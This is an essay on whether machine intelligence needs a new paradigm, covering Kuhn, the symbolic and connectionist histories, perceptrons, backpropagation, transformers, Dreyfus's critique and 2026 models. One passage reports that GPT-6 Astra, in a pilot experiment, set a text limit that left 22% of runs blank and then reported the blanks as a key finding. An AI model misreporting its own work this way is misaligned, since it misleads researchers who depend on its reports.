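# Is machine intelligence at least one paradigm shift away?

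## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to get machines to do what people do by thinking, such as hold a conversation, plan a journey, recognise a face or prove a theorem. John McCarthy and colleagues named the field in a 1955 proposal, which started from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence could be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Programs have improved enormously since then, but critics have kept making much the same complaint. They grant that a program works, but say that it relies on engineering techniques that happen to suit the task, and that a machine with real intelligence would need a different basic approach. Many of them say that the field needs a new paradigm. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn popularised this word for a shared way of doing research, with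 its own model problems, methods and standard of success.

### The argument in four steps

Critics seldom write the complaint out as an argument. Written out, it goes like this:

1. Present AI programs are brittle assemblies of engineering devices.
2. A brittle assembly of engineering devices is not genuine intelligence.
3. More of the same (larger programs, more data, more computing power) will not make it so. That will take at least one change of basic approach.
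4. Genuine machine intelligence is therefore far off.

A critic may deny any one of these and keep the rest, so it pays to take them separately.

Brittleness, in step 1, means that a program fails sharply when a task differs slightly from those its makers prepared it for. Nautilus' *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* gives two examples from image recognition. One program took an apple for an iPod after someone propped a paper label reading "iPod" against it, and another took a bus lying on its side in the snow for a snowplow. Both programs are years old, so the examples explain the charge but don't show whether it still holds. Step 1 also contains a second charge, that the programs are assemblies of engineering devices, and either charge can be true without the other. An airliner is an assembly of engineering devices but isn't brittle, while an image recogniser can have a uniform design and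 still fail on an apple with a label.

Step 2 is the philosophical one. Alan Turing, who in 1950 proposed judging a machine by whether its typed answers could pass for a person's, wanted to "permit every kind of engineering technique" in building it. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, likewise argues that what Turing called "donkey work" is enough if the resulting program meets all the criteria for intelligence. Someone who accepts this rejects step 2, but can still believe that today's programs do not meet the criteria and that enlarging them won't help.

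The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is a typical proponent of step 3. In O'Reilly's *AI needs a training reboot*, written when the field worked mainly on recognising objects in pictures, he urged researchers to think about "what other paradigms we might need" for common sense, planning, analogy and reasoning. The opposing view is that scaling (enlarging a model, its data and its computing power without changing the method) will supply what is missing. Someone who holds that view can still agree that present programs are brittle and unintelligent, and even that success is far off, if they expect chips and data to come slowly.

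Step 4 follows from the other three only if new paradigms arrive slowly. Someone who expects one within five years can still accept the first three steps. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has argued that progress will be slow by comparing machine intelligence to the detection of gravitational waves. Einstein predicted the waves in 1916, and Rainer Weiss sketched the successful detection method in 1967, but nobody detected one until 2015. Brooks suggested that machine intelligence might take two hundred years, or five hundred, or more. But historical comparisons like this can easily be used to support the opposite view. MIT Technology Review (2017) pointed out that nearly every AI advance then in the news depended on a technique from the mid-1980s. This could be read as evidence of a thirty-year wait, or as a sign that the next approach may already have been published.

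### The programs in question

Rapaport counts two main paradigms in AI research so far. In one of them, symbolic AI, people write explicit rules that a program applies to explicit symbols. A simple example is ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. An ELIZA-style rule might respond to "I am" followed by some words with "How long have you been" followed by the same words. The program would then answer "I am sad" with "How long have you been sad?" without having any representation of sadness. Rapaport describes a session in which a user, pretending to be Hamlet, got a new idea about the play when ELIZA happened to repeat an earlier remark at an apt moment. The user exclaimed, "How interesting! I never thought of that!"

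The other paradigm is connectionism, the view that intelligence arises from neural networks. A neural network consists of many simple numerical units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum on, usually after some further simple operation. Training sets the weights. For example, a unit that should output 1 for an apple might have two inputs, roundness 0.9 and redness 0.8, and starting weights of 0.5 and −0.5. Its output is 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.05, which is 0.95 too low. The training procedure changes each weight by a small fraction of the error times that weight's input. With a fraction of one tenth, the weights become about 0.59 and −0.42, and the output rises to 0.19. After enough rounds on enough pictures, with millions or billions of weights, the outputs become accurate without anybody having written down what an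 apple looks like. In a network with many layers, the procedure must also work out how much each inner weight contributed to the error, a problem that the mid-1980s technique solved.

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. Given the input "The capital of Norway is", it assigns a probability to every possible next piece, with a high one for "Oslo" if training has gone well. Software then picks a piece, adds it to the text and runs the network again, producing an answer one piece at a time. Some critics call this super-autocomplete. That is a fair description of the output, but it doesn't specify what the network has to compute internally to predict well.

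Companies now train their LLMs further by reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. Suppose the problem is 17 × 24. The model might produce eight worked attempts. An ordinary program compares each final answer with 408, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more probable. Nobody has to supply a worked solution. The method works much better for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result, than for literary criticism.

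People use a model inside a harness, which is ordinary software that gives the model tools, stores its notes and runs it in a loop. The harness can matter as much as the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had done badly on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, and once the record passed 175,000 characters it also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old moves instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with the same weights.

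A good part of what looked like an inability to learn was therefore forgetting caused by the harness. A defender of step 1 might reply that a model that needs such support is exactly what "assembly" means. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the games, has some sympathy with this view. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it says it believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that matches people across most intellectual tasks, should be able to solve the games with the plain harness.

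### Three readings of "genuine intelligence"

Everything from step 2 onwards depends on what "genuine intelligence" means. Some people mean performance across many tasks, some mean efficiency in learning new skills, and others mean having a mind that understands.

The performance reading is the easiest to make exact. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter boiled some seventy definitions down to an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, give a formula in the same spirit. Let Q be a probability distribution over tasks, and let f(M, t) be the score of model M on task t, from 0 to 1. Then

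generality of M = the expected value of f(M, t), with t drawn at random from Q.

Dhar and colleagues contrast this with the idea that a hidden property, "intelligence itself", explains the scores. They think evaluation can do without that idea. They add that one must look at how success varies with difficulty as well as at the average, because two models can have the same average while one fails only at the hardest tasks and the other only at trivial ones.

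Much of the dispute about AGI is about which tasks go into Q. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, counts only intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer, and asks whether an AI does most of them as well as most human experts. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, count almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do and conclude that LLMs already qualify. According to Johnson's summary for the University of California, their evidence comes in three tiers: adequate conversation, expert work such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problems, and revolutionary science. The best LLMs meet the first two, and few humans meet the third.

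Definitions of AGI also differ on whether learning efficiency counts. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By that standard, a program could have every human skill and still fall short if it needed far more examples than a human to learn them. Chen and colleagues reject this requirement, arguing that a chess master who took ten years to reach mastery plays just as well as one who took a year. Elisa Freschi, answering them in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, objected that an infant learns to speak from so little that the two processes must differ in kind, since the baby recognises a pattern while the LLM relies on sheer volume of data. The chess comparison seems right about skills a system already has, but it doesn't address the skills a system has yet to learn, which are the ones for which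 efficiency matters.

Philosophers mostly have the third reading, understanding, in mind. In the same discussion at Daily Nous, Tim Maudlin gave the old counterexample of a look-up table large enough to list a suitable reply to every possible typed input. It would converse faultlessly, but nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin argued that intelligence therefore cannot consist in behaviour alone, and that how the output is produced also matters. We do judge other people by their behaviour, but we also have the evidence that their brains are like ours. Rapaport, following Turing, holds that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether we take a program to be intelligent, since we credit one another with thought without inspecting neurons.

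The look-up table example shows that good output does not logically guarantee a mind. Whether an LLM resembles the table is a separate question. The table would be larger than the visible universe, so an LLM, which is not, cannot work by storing every reply. Maudlin answered that LLMs prove an unintelligent system can be of manageable size, but this assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

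Judged by performance, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra falls short of a competent member of staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave several models routine work from their research organisation, Epoch AI, and marked it as they would an employee's. Astra met 65% of the requirements, level with the best of its rivals, but the researchers would have rejected or sent back its work on every task. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the text limit for the models it was testing so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported the blanks as a key finding about those models.

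Astra does much better on learning efficiency. With a harness that preserved its reasoning, it needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the puzzle games' levels. ARC Prize had expected this measure to keep separating people from machines. However, the action count excludes everything that went into training, as well as cost, which ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* treats as part of efficiency. That run cost $17,332, whereas the human testers cost about $13 per game attempted. ARC Prize does not call Astra an AGI, reasoning that the games are closed-ended, unlike the world.

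Astra's scores are not enough to establish whether it understands. While playing, it wrote compact notes on where the objects were, what rules governed them and which moves had to come next. Chen and colleagues hold that a model of the world requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed, and on that view the notes are good evidence that Astra has one. Maudlin would want to know how Astra came to write them.

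The meaning of step 3 therefore depends on which reading we choose. Researchers can measure a shortfall in performance or learning efficiency and see whether present methods close it. But if what's missing is understanding in Maudlin's sense, no score could show by itself that the field had found it, or that finding it had required a new paradigm.

### The strongest systems in December 2026

The leading models of late 2026 are LLMs that can work for many hours inside a harness, and they are well past mistakes like the mislabelled apples. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that, in testing before release, the company's newest model settled two unsolved questions about the physics of black holes, produced original designs for three working electronic devices and, in 30 hours, put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. The best models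 win over 90% of their runs at the base difficulty of Slay the Spire, a strategy game that they struggled to beat six months earlier (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny keyboard into a games console, for which there seem to be no public instructions. The model read the code of the two apps that control the keyboard and wrote six working games at the first attempt. Mollick calls this level of ability "Jagged AGI", and the gaps are now harder to describe than plain errors. When asked to recreate a punishing literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and to make it fun, Fable first produced an accurate but joyless website without noticing anything wrong. These systems also still fail at ordinary office work often enough to matter. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's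 own tasks, and none met the standard for an employee. A defence of step 1 today has to rest on failures of judgement in open-ended work.

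## Past changes of method in AI and whether they were paradigm shifts

AI researchers have changed their basic methods several times since 1956. Those changes are the best evidence on step 3 of the argument, because they give some idea of how large the next change might have to be and where it might come from. Most of them weren't paradigm shifts in Kuhn's sense, although people often use the term for all of them.

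### Kuhn's account of scientific change

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn thought that a mature science spends most of its time on what he called normal science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Thomas Kuhn* compares this work to doing crosswords: researchers expect their puzzles to have solutions, know roughly what a solution will look like, and take the guiding theory for granted. They usually ignore or explain away results that don't fit (anomalies). They lose confidence in the theory only when stubborn anomalies accumulate and disrupt everyday work, which Kuhn called a crisis. A revolution follows if the community adopts a rival theory that solves the worst anomalies and keeps most of the old theory's problem-solving power, though the rival may not explain everything the old theory did.

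Kuhn also called rival paradigms incommensurable, meaning that they share no common measure. Many people in the seventeenth century faulted Newton's theory of gravity because it had bodies attract one another at a distance and gave no underlying mechanism. Once the theory had become the model for others, physicists no longer saw this as a fault. Coulomb's law of electrical attraction also gave no mechanism, and its likeness to Newton's law counted in its favour. The standard for a good theory had changed along with the theory. Kuhn thought rival paradigms could still be compared, but that no neutral rule could settle the comparison.

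The philosopher Margaret Masterman complained that Kuhn used "paradigm" in many ways, and in a 1970 postscript he tried to sort them out. One sense is the disciplinary matrix, which is everything a research community shares, including theories, instruments, values and even metaphysics. Another is the exemplar, a single admired piece of work that others copy, such as Lavoisier's use of the balance in chemistry. Researchers get from it new puzzles, ways of attacking them, and a standard for judging the answers. Kuhn thought that agreement on exemplars holds the rest of the matrix together. A field without such agreement is in a pre-paradigm period, in which competing schools spend much of their energy arguing about fundamentals.

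Kuhn was describing the natural sciences, and as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, he did not see the same pattern in the social sciences or the humanities. AI is hard to fit into his account because much of it is engineering. Engineers can drop a method because something else works better, without deciding that the ideas behind it were false.

### The symbolic programme

Neural networks are older than the name "artificial intelligence". In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described a simplified neuron that adds up weighted inputs and fires if the sum exceeds a threshold. Their work fed into cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in animals and machines. John McCarthy admitted that he invented the name "artificial intelligence" partly to get away from cybernetics (quoted in Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, *Neurons Spike Back*,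 2018). The symbolic programme that took shape around the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 was therefore a rebellion against an existing approach.

The founders of symbolic AI proposed to model reasoning directly and to ignore the brain. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's Logic Theorist, written in 1956, searched for proofs of theorems in logic by applying explicit rules to formulas. The idea that thinking is calculation with symbols goes back at least to Leibniz in the seventeenth century, but the stored-program computer was new, and it let researchers write the rules as software and run them. Data played almost no part in this work. The programs of the 1960s and early 1970s worked in artificial settings such as board games, geometry and simulated toy blocks. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, two leaders of the research programme, called one of these settings "a fairyland".

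Newell and Simon (1976), in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, gave the programme its most careful statement. A physical symbol system contains symbols, which are physical patterns, and combines them into larger structures called expressions. An expression designates an object if, by having the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. In a chess program, for example, a pattern in memory designates the white queen if the program's choice of move depends, through that pattern, on where the queen stands. The system can also interpret an expression that designates a process, which means it can carry out that process. Newell and Simon hypothesised that being such a system is necessary and sufficient for general intelligent action. They meant that anything with general intelligence will turn out on inspection to be a physical symbol system, and that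 a large enough physical symbol system can be organised to be intelligent.

Newell and Simon meant their hypothesis as an empirical claim that evidence could overturn. Whether LLMs have overturned it depends on what counts as a symbol. The article *Physical symbol system* reports an objection by the computer scientists David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau that if any signal counts, including the zeros and ones in a computer's memory, only dualists and mystics would deny that a symbol system is sufficient for intelligence. An LLM is then a physical symbol system like any other program, and its successes don't count against the hypothesis. If a symbol has to stand for something the programmers had in mind, such as a queen, an LLM looks like a counterexample to the claim that symbols are necessary for intelligence, unless training produces something equivalent to symbols inside the network. Researchers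 moved away from the symbolic programme without settling which meaning of "symbol" the hypothesis should use.

### The perceptron controversy

Work in the older tradition continued after 1956. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, announced the perceptron in 1958 with US Navy funding. His Mark I machine had 400 photoelectric cells wired to 512 intermediate units, which fed eight output units. Electric motors turned the dials that stored the adjustable weights. McCulloch and Pitts had supplied the model of the neuron, and Donald Hebb had suggested in 1949 that the brain learns by strengthening connections. Rosenblatt added a working procedure that let a machine correct its own weights from examples. The *New York Times* told readers to expect a device that would recognise its surroundings without human training.

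The perceptron had a weakness that a little algebra brings out. Suppose a unit has two inputs, x and y, each either 0 or 1, with weights a and b, and fires when ax + by is greater than a threshold t. We want it to compute exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one input is 1. The four cases require:

- for inputs 0 and 0, no firing, so t is at least 0;
- for inputs 1 and 0, firing, so a is greater than t;
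- for inputs 0 and 1, firing, so b is greater than t;
- for inputs 1 and 1, no firing, so a + b is at most t.

But if a and b are each greater than t, then a + b is greater than 2t, which is at least t because t is not negative. The last requirement contradicts the other three, so no choice of weights will work, however long the training goes on.

Adding one unit between the inputs and the output removes the difficulty. This inner unit has a threshold of 1.5, so it fires only when both inputs are 1, and it connects to the output unit with a weight of −2. The inputs also connect directly to the output unit with weights of 1, and the output unit has a threshold of 0.5. When only one input is on, the output unit receives 1 and fires. When both are on, it receives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and does not fire.

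The main results of Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* (1969) were subtler than the first of these facts, though popular histories say the book killed neural networks by proving it. They studied machines like Rosenblatt's, in which fixed intermediate units each take input from part of the image and only the final layer learns. They proved that to tell whether the number of black points is odd or even, at least one intermediate unit must take input from the entire image. (Exclusive-or is the version with two points.) Telling whether a figure is all in one piece is nearly as demanding. On a grid of 100 by 100 points, it requires units that each take input from many hundreds of points. This defeated the purpose of the design, which was to combine many small pieces of local evidence. A conventional computer could do both tasks with a short program.

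Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, examined how researchers came to treat these theorems as a verdict on the whole approach. He studied the technical literature and interviewed 42 people, including Minsky, Papert and several of their opponents. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block had replied in 1970 that people can't see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots either. A machine with the same limitation is a partial success for someone trying to model human perception. Bernard Widrow, who led a rival network project at Stanford, told Olazaran that the proofs were irrelevant because his group had been working on much more elaborate machines. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" about networks with several layers of adjustable weights, and they called the matter an important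 research problem.

Most of the opposition had already left the field when the book appeared. Widrow had moved into signal processing. The group at the Stanford Research Institute had turned to symbolic AI and was building a robot called Shakey. Rosenblatt carried on with small grants and died in a boating accident in 1971. In *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, Olazaran (1996) concludes that symbolic AI's growing institutional power produced the official story that mathematics had shown further progress to be impossible. He adds that researchers rewrote this history when neural networks revived in the 1980s. Papert also came to distrust the standard version, and in *One AI or Many?* he retold it as a fairy tale about two sister sciences.

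Olazaran argues convincingly that Minsky and Papert's theorems did not prove what people took them to prove. The theorems refuted one kind of machine, but the profession abandoned the other kinds too. He is less convincing about why the approach collapsed, because his method assumes part of the answer. He holds that the winning side's technical superiority resulted from the settlement of the controversy and so cannot have caused it. Yet his own interviews suggest a technical cause. Researchers knew that extra layers would help but had no good method of training them. Marshall Yovits, who had handled Rosenblatt's funding at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that a larger machine would have been pointless with the hardware of the time.

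### The rise and fall of expert systems

Symbolic AI soon ran into trouble too. Its founders had promised the American military translation and robots, and in the decade after 1966 funders on both sides of the Atlantic began to withdraw. Symbolic AI recovered in the 1980s by taking its rules from human specialists. Edward Feigenbaum had told Newell and Simon in 1967 that chess and logic were toy problems. His alternative was the expert system, a program that stores a specialist's knowledge as hundreds or thousands of rules such as "if the patient has a fever, look for an infection". A separate component, the inference engine, selects which rules to apply and when. MYCIN diagnosed blood infections with about 600 rules, and other systems configured computers, traced faults in locomotives or looked for mineral deposits.

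The reasoning was the old symbolic reasoning with some probability added. Cheaper memory made it possible to store so many rules, but people still had to extract them from experts by hand. Cardon and colleagues give two reasons for the collapse at the end of the decade. The systems became extremely complicated but still did little in areas such as recognising shapes or producing speech. Companies also had to sell them with very expensive specialised computers just as the personal computer was taking over. The most ambitious project of this type, Douglas Lenat's Cyc, tried to write down common sense in general. Cardon and colleagues say that everyone in AI admired it but nobody used it.

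By the early 1990s researchers had almost stopped using the term "artificial intelligence". This is the closest the field has come to a Kuhnian crisis. After a great deal of work, people had concluded that they would never finish writing down the rules, though no experiment had refuted the idea that intelligence consists in following rules.

### Backpropagation and the wait for ImageNet

The missing method for training several layers was backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published in its best-known form in 1986. It starts from the error at the output and works backwards. For example, a chain might have one input, one inner unit and one output. If the input is 1, the first weight is 0.5 and the second weight is 2, then the inner unit has the value 0.5 and the output is 1. If the output should have been 0, the procedure lowers both weights. A tiny increase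 in the second weight changes the output by half the size of that increase, because the inner unit's value is 0.5. A tiny increase in the first weight changes the output by twice the size of that increase, because the second weight doubles it. The procedure therefore lowers the first weight by four times as much as the second.

This method would not have worked with Rosenblatt's units. Their output jumps from 0 to 1 at a sharp threshold, so a tiny change in a weight usually makes no difference to the output and the calculation gives zero. Rumelhart and colleagues used units whose output rises smoothly. Seppo Linnainmaa had formulated the method in 1970 and Paul Werbos in 1974, before their 1986 work. Olazaran reports that Werbos met resistance to the idea of applying it to neural networks.

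In 1969 Minsky and Papert wrote that someone might find a "powerful convergence theorem" for networks with many layers. Nobody had done so by 1986, when Rumelhart and colleagues admitted that they could not guarantee a solution but reported that the method had worked in their tests. In 1988 Minsky and Papert replied that little had changed, and the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that networks could not explain why anyone who can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John".

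Researchers in machine learning later had the same dispute about guarantees. In 1989 Yann LeCun trained a neural network to read handwritten postal codes from a collection of 9,298 digits, and banks later used such networks to read cheques. From 1992, however, many researchers preferred another method, the support vector machine. Its training problem is convex, which means roughly that the landscape of possible errors has a single valley and training is certain to reach the bottom, whereas a neural network's landscape has many valleys and there is no such guarantee. Support vector machines also did very well on the small datasets of the time. A computer-vision researcher interviewed by Cardon and colleagues remembered LeCun presenting a ten-layer network that worked no better than its predecessors, and protesting that it needed more data.

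He was right about the data. In 2009 Fei-Fei Li and colleagues introduced ImageNet, a collection that grew to about 14 million pictures, labelled by thousands of people hired through an online labour market. In the same year another group showed that graphics chips could train a network up to seventy times faster. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton combined the two and in 2012 entered the annual ImageNet contest, which used 1.2 million training pictures in a thousand categories. The interviewed researcher recalled that the three best rival entries had error rates of 27.03%, 27.18% and 27.68%, against 17% for the network. The winners' paper gives the contest result as 15.3% against 26.2% for the runner-up, counting an error when the right label was not among a program's five best guesses.

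The rival teams had designed by hand the features their programs looked for, such as edges, corners and changes of contrast, while the network learned its own. In the same interview, the researcher said that Li asked LeCun whether these models were really so different from the ones he had invented in the 1980s, and LeCun replied that they were exactly the same. That is a slight exaggeration, since training had improved in several ways in between, but the main ingredients were old. According to MIT Technology Review, enough computing power arrived 26 years after the 1986 paper. The hand-designed features lost a contest that their own designers took seriously, and most of the field dropped them within a few years, although no one had shown them to be wrong.

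### The transformer and trained reasoning

The next change was in networks for text. These had mostly been recurrent, reading one word at a time and carrying a running summary forward. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, which relies instead on an operation called attention. For every word, the network computes three lists of numbers, called the query, key and value. It compares the query of one word with the keys of the others to get a score for each, turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and averages the values weighted by those shares. In "the dog chased the cat because it was angry", the query for "it" might score 3 against "dog" and 1 against "cat". If we ignore the other words, the shares are about 0.88 and 0.12, so the network's representation of "it" consists mostly of information about the dog.

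Attention was three years old by then, since Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues had added it to recurrent networks for translation in 2014. The 2017 group removed the recurrent part. A recurrent network can't process the tenth word until it has processed the ninth, but a transformer can process all the words of a training text at once, which suits graphics chips. Researchers could then train much larger networks on text from much of the internet. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, and according to Scott Alexander's May 2026 essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, researchers spent most of that time scaling up. Recurrent networks fell out of favour because they were slow to train, although nobody had shown that they couldn't do the job.

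In 2024 OpenAI released the first widely used model trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. The training works as in the multiplication example. Learning from reward is about as old as AI. Arthur Samuel wrote a draughts program in the 1950s that improved by playing, and Ronald Williams, of the backpropagation paper, published a standard formula for training networks by reward in 1992. The method was of little use for mathematical reasoning before LLMs, because a network with random weights almost never produces a correct solution to reward. An LLM already trained on a great deal of mathematics succeeds often enough for the training to get started. The new models also use far more computing power when answering. The change added a stage of training to the transformer and replaced nothing.

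### How well the changes fit Kuhn's pattern

The move from rules that people write to rules that machines learn is the best candidate for a revolution. Cardon and colleagues tried to date it by counting citations. From Web of Science, a database of academic publications, they took 65,522 papers that used symbolic terms such as "expert system" and "theorem prover", and 106,278 that used connectionist terms such as "perceptron" and "deep learning". They tracked the ratio of citations to the two sets from 1935 to 2005, adjusting for the total number of publications. Connectionist work led in the early days of cybernetics, symbolic work led from the mid-1960s to the early 1990s, and connectionist work was clearly ahead again from the mid-1990s. In a separate analysis of papers that mention AI, they mapped which of the hundred most cited authors appear in the same reference lists, and found two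 distinct camps.

The dates are surprising, since the researchers they interviewed described the years from 1995 to 2007 as a terrible time for neural networks. The dates and the interviews can both be right, because the ratio compares networks only with symbolic AI, and the search terms leave out support vector machines, which were the main competition by then. The search would also pick up papers by chemists and engineers who used small networks to fit curves. The citation data do show that symbolic AI had lost its lead some fifteen years before the ImageNet contest, so the popular story that the contest overthrew it cannot be right.

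Some of what happened does look like Kuhn's description. The two sides disagreed about what a good solution was, as followers of rival paradigms should. Supporters of convex methods wanted a guarantee that training would find the best answer, while LeCun argued that if networks worked without one, there was something wrong with the theory. Hinton took a thought to be a large pattern of neural activity, whereas the symbolic researchers had taken it to be something like a sentence in logic. The change also brought a loss of the kind Kuhn described, because the winning network's designers could not explain why it looked for a particular corner or edge, as people who designed features by hand could.

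Other features of these changes do not fit the idea of a paradigm shift well. Symbolic AI's crisis came around 1990, but neural networks did not then solve the puzzles that had caused it, such as common sense. When neural networks later won in computer vision, that field was not in crisis, and the interviewed researcher remembered its members as excited about ImageNet. The vision researchers accepted defeat quickly because both sides were using the same test, which is hard to reconcile with incommensurability. One could object that agreeing to judge by error rate alone already favoured neural networks. This is partly true, but the vision researchers had set up the contest themselves.

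AI also probably had no paradigm to overthrow. A field in which two schools argue for decades about what thinking is, each with its own model problems, resembles Kuhn's pre-paradigm period. On this view, AI reached its first real consensus in the years after 2012 and has not yet gone through a paradigm shift. The opposing argument is that symbolic AI did dominate for at least twenty years. From 1964 to 1974, a small group at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75% of the money that the US Air Force and the Pentagon's research agency spent on AI. But dominance in funding does not establish consensus, and Rosenblatt's allies never accepted that they had been wrong. At most one of the changes described here was therefore a revolution: the shift to deep networks, which took about twenty-five years from backpropagation to general adoption. Expert systems, the transformer and trained reasoning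 were large improvements within an existing tradition.

### What would count as the missing paradigm

Anyone who says that AI needs a new paradigm should be able to say how we would recognise one. Kuhn's notion of an exemplar gives a reasonable test. A piece of work would have to solve a problem on which enlarged versions of present methods had kept failing. Other researchers would then have to copy its approach and start judging their own results by its standard. Suppose someone built a machine that went on learning from its daily work for years. If it did so with a better harness around an LLM, that would be normal science. If it had no separate training phase, and other laboratories rebuilt their systems along the same lines, it would be fair to speak of a new paradigm.

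In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander suggests a scale for the many cases that would fall in between. He treats AI methods as a family tree and asks how recent the common ancestor of AGI and today's LLMs would be. His branching points are neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer and the LLM in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and trained reasoning in 2024. LeCun expects the first AGI to use deep learning but not LLMs, which would put the split between 2010 and 2017. Marcus expects deep learning to combine with something else. Alexander thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks of some sort, since the brain is one. But the brain only loosely resembles artificial networks, so this supports neural networks in general much more than the kind we have.

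The scale is useful because it turns a yes-or-no question into one of degree, and Alexander uses it to estimate how long a change of a given size might take. One weakness is that it treats methods as branches of a family tree, but methods can merge. AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, combined neural networks with a search through possible moves, and search was a speciality of symbolic AI. A system of the kind Marcus wants would also have two parents, and its distance from an LLM would depend on which one we counted from. The scale's dates are also inconsistent, because some mark when a method was invented and others when it caught on. Backpropagation isn't on the list. If "modern deep learning" were dated to 1986 instead of 2010, a successor that shares only that ancestor with LLMs would be a much more distant relative.

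Both sides can find support in this history. Critics of LLMs point out that the leading method has repeatedly been replaced, often soon after experts had dismissed its successor. Specialists in the 1970s thought neural networks were finished, and many still did in 2007, so critics consider specialists' present confidence in LLMs weak evidence. On the other side, nearly all the winning ideas had been published years or decades before they won, and what changed in the meantime was mostly the supply of data and computing power. Richard Sutton argued in "The Bitter Lesson" (2019) that general methods which exploit more computation win in the end. This history also suggests looking for a successor to LLMs among existing ideas. MIT Technology Review advised its readers in 2017 to watch researchers who persist with ideas that don't quite work yet, as Hinton did in the 1980s.

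The old ideas that eventually succeeded may not be typical. Many others are still obscure after decades of faster computers, so age and neglect alone don't make an idea promising. More computing power is not always enough either. The clearest example is Rosenblatt's perceptron, which provably could not tell whether a large image had an odd or even number of filled points, however many units or training examples it had, as long as each intermediate unit was connected to only a limited number of points. A critic who said in 1969 that adding more units and examples would fail was correct. But the remedy was more adjustable layers and a way to train them, which Rosenblatt's side had been looking for all along, and it came from within the tradition the critics wanted to abandon. So even if enlarging LLMs will not produce genuine intelligence, a new paradigm may not be needed.

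## The view that present programs are collections of tricks

Minsky and Papert could prove that a perceptron would fail at certain tasks. Critics of other AI programs have usually had to argue instead from how a program gets its right answers. They say it uses tricks, meaning procedures that give right answers on the cases people usually try, but for reasons that have little to do with the ability the program seems to display.

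### Dreyfus and the first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the charge early, in a report for the RAND Corporation. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) described a dramatic early success followed by unexpected difficulty in game playing, problem solving and translation. Pattern recognition, Dreyfus added, had seen no simple early successes. In translation the early success was a mechanical dictionary, which a researcher had working by 1954. Over the next ten years five American government agencies spent about $16 million on translation, and learned mainly that grammar and meaning were far more complicated than anyone had suspected. The dictionary didn't help with the hard part, choosing among a word's meanings by context, even though a program that replaces one word at a time looks like most of a translator.

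The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on translation, called the underlying mistake the first-step fallacy, which is to take a successful first step as evidence that more steps of the same kind will reach the goal. Two of Dreyfus's targets, Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that by this definition the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards the moon. He also compared AI researchers to alchemists, who had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries failing to make gold from lead. He added that people did eventually make gold from lead, but only after they had given up alchemy and worked at the level of the atomic nucleus.

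Dreyfus used chess to argue that AI could not reach its goal by extending its existing methods. He quoted a player thinking aloud, who said "Again I notice that one of his pieces is not defended" and then worked through possible moves one by one, which Dreyfus called counting out. Simon and his colleagues estimated that a player considers fewer than a hundred positions before a move. Dreyfus thought this left no room for checking every piece and its possible defenders. He concluded that the player had "zeroed in" on the undefended piece by some other process, in which the look of the whole board, at the edge of attention, made one area seem promising. He thought people also had special abilities to tell what is essential in a problem and to tolerate ambiguity, and that digital computers could have none of these three abilities. He distinguished four types of intelligent activity and thought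 that two of them, which included understanding ordinary language and playing chess, would not see significant progress until there was a different kind of machine.

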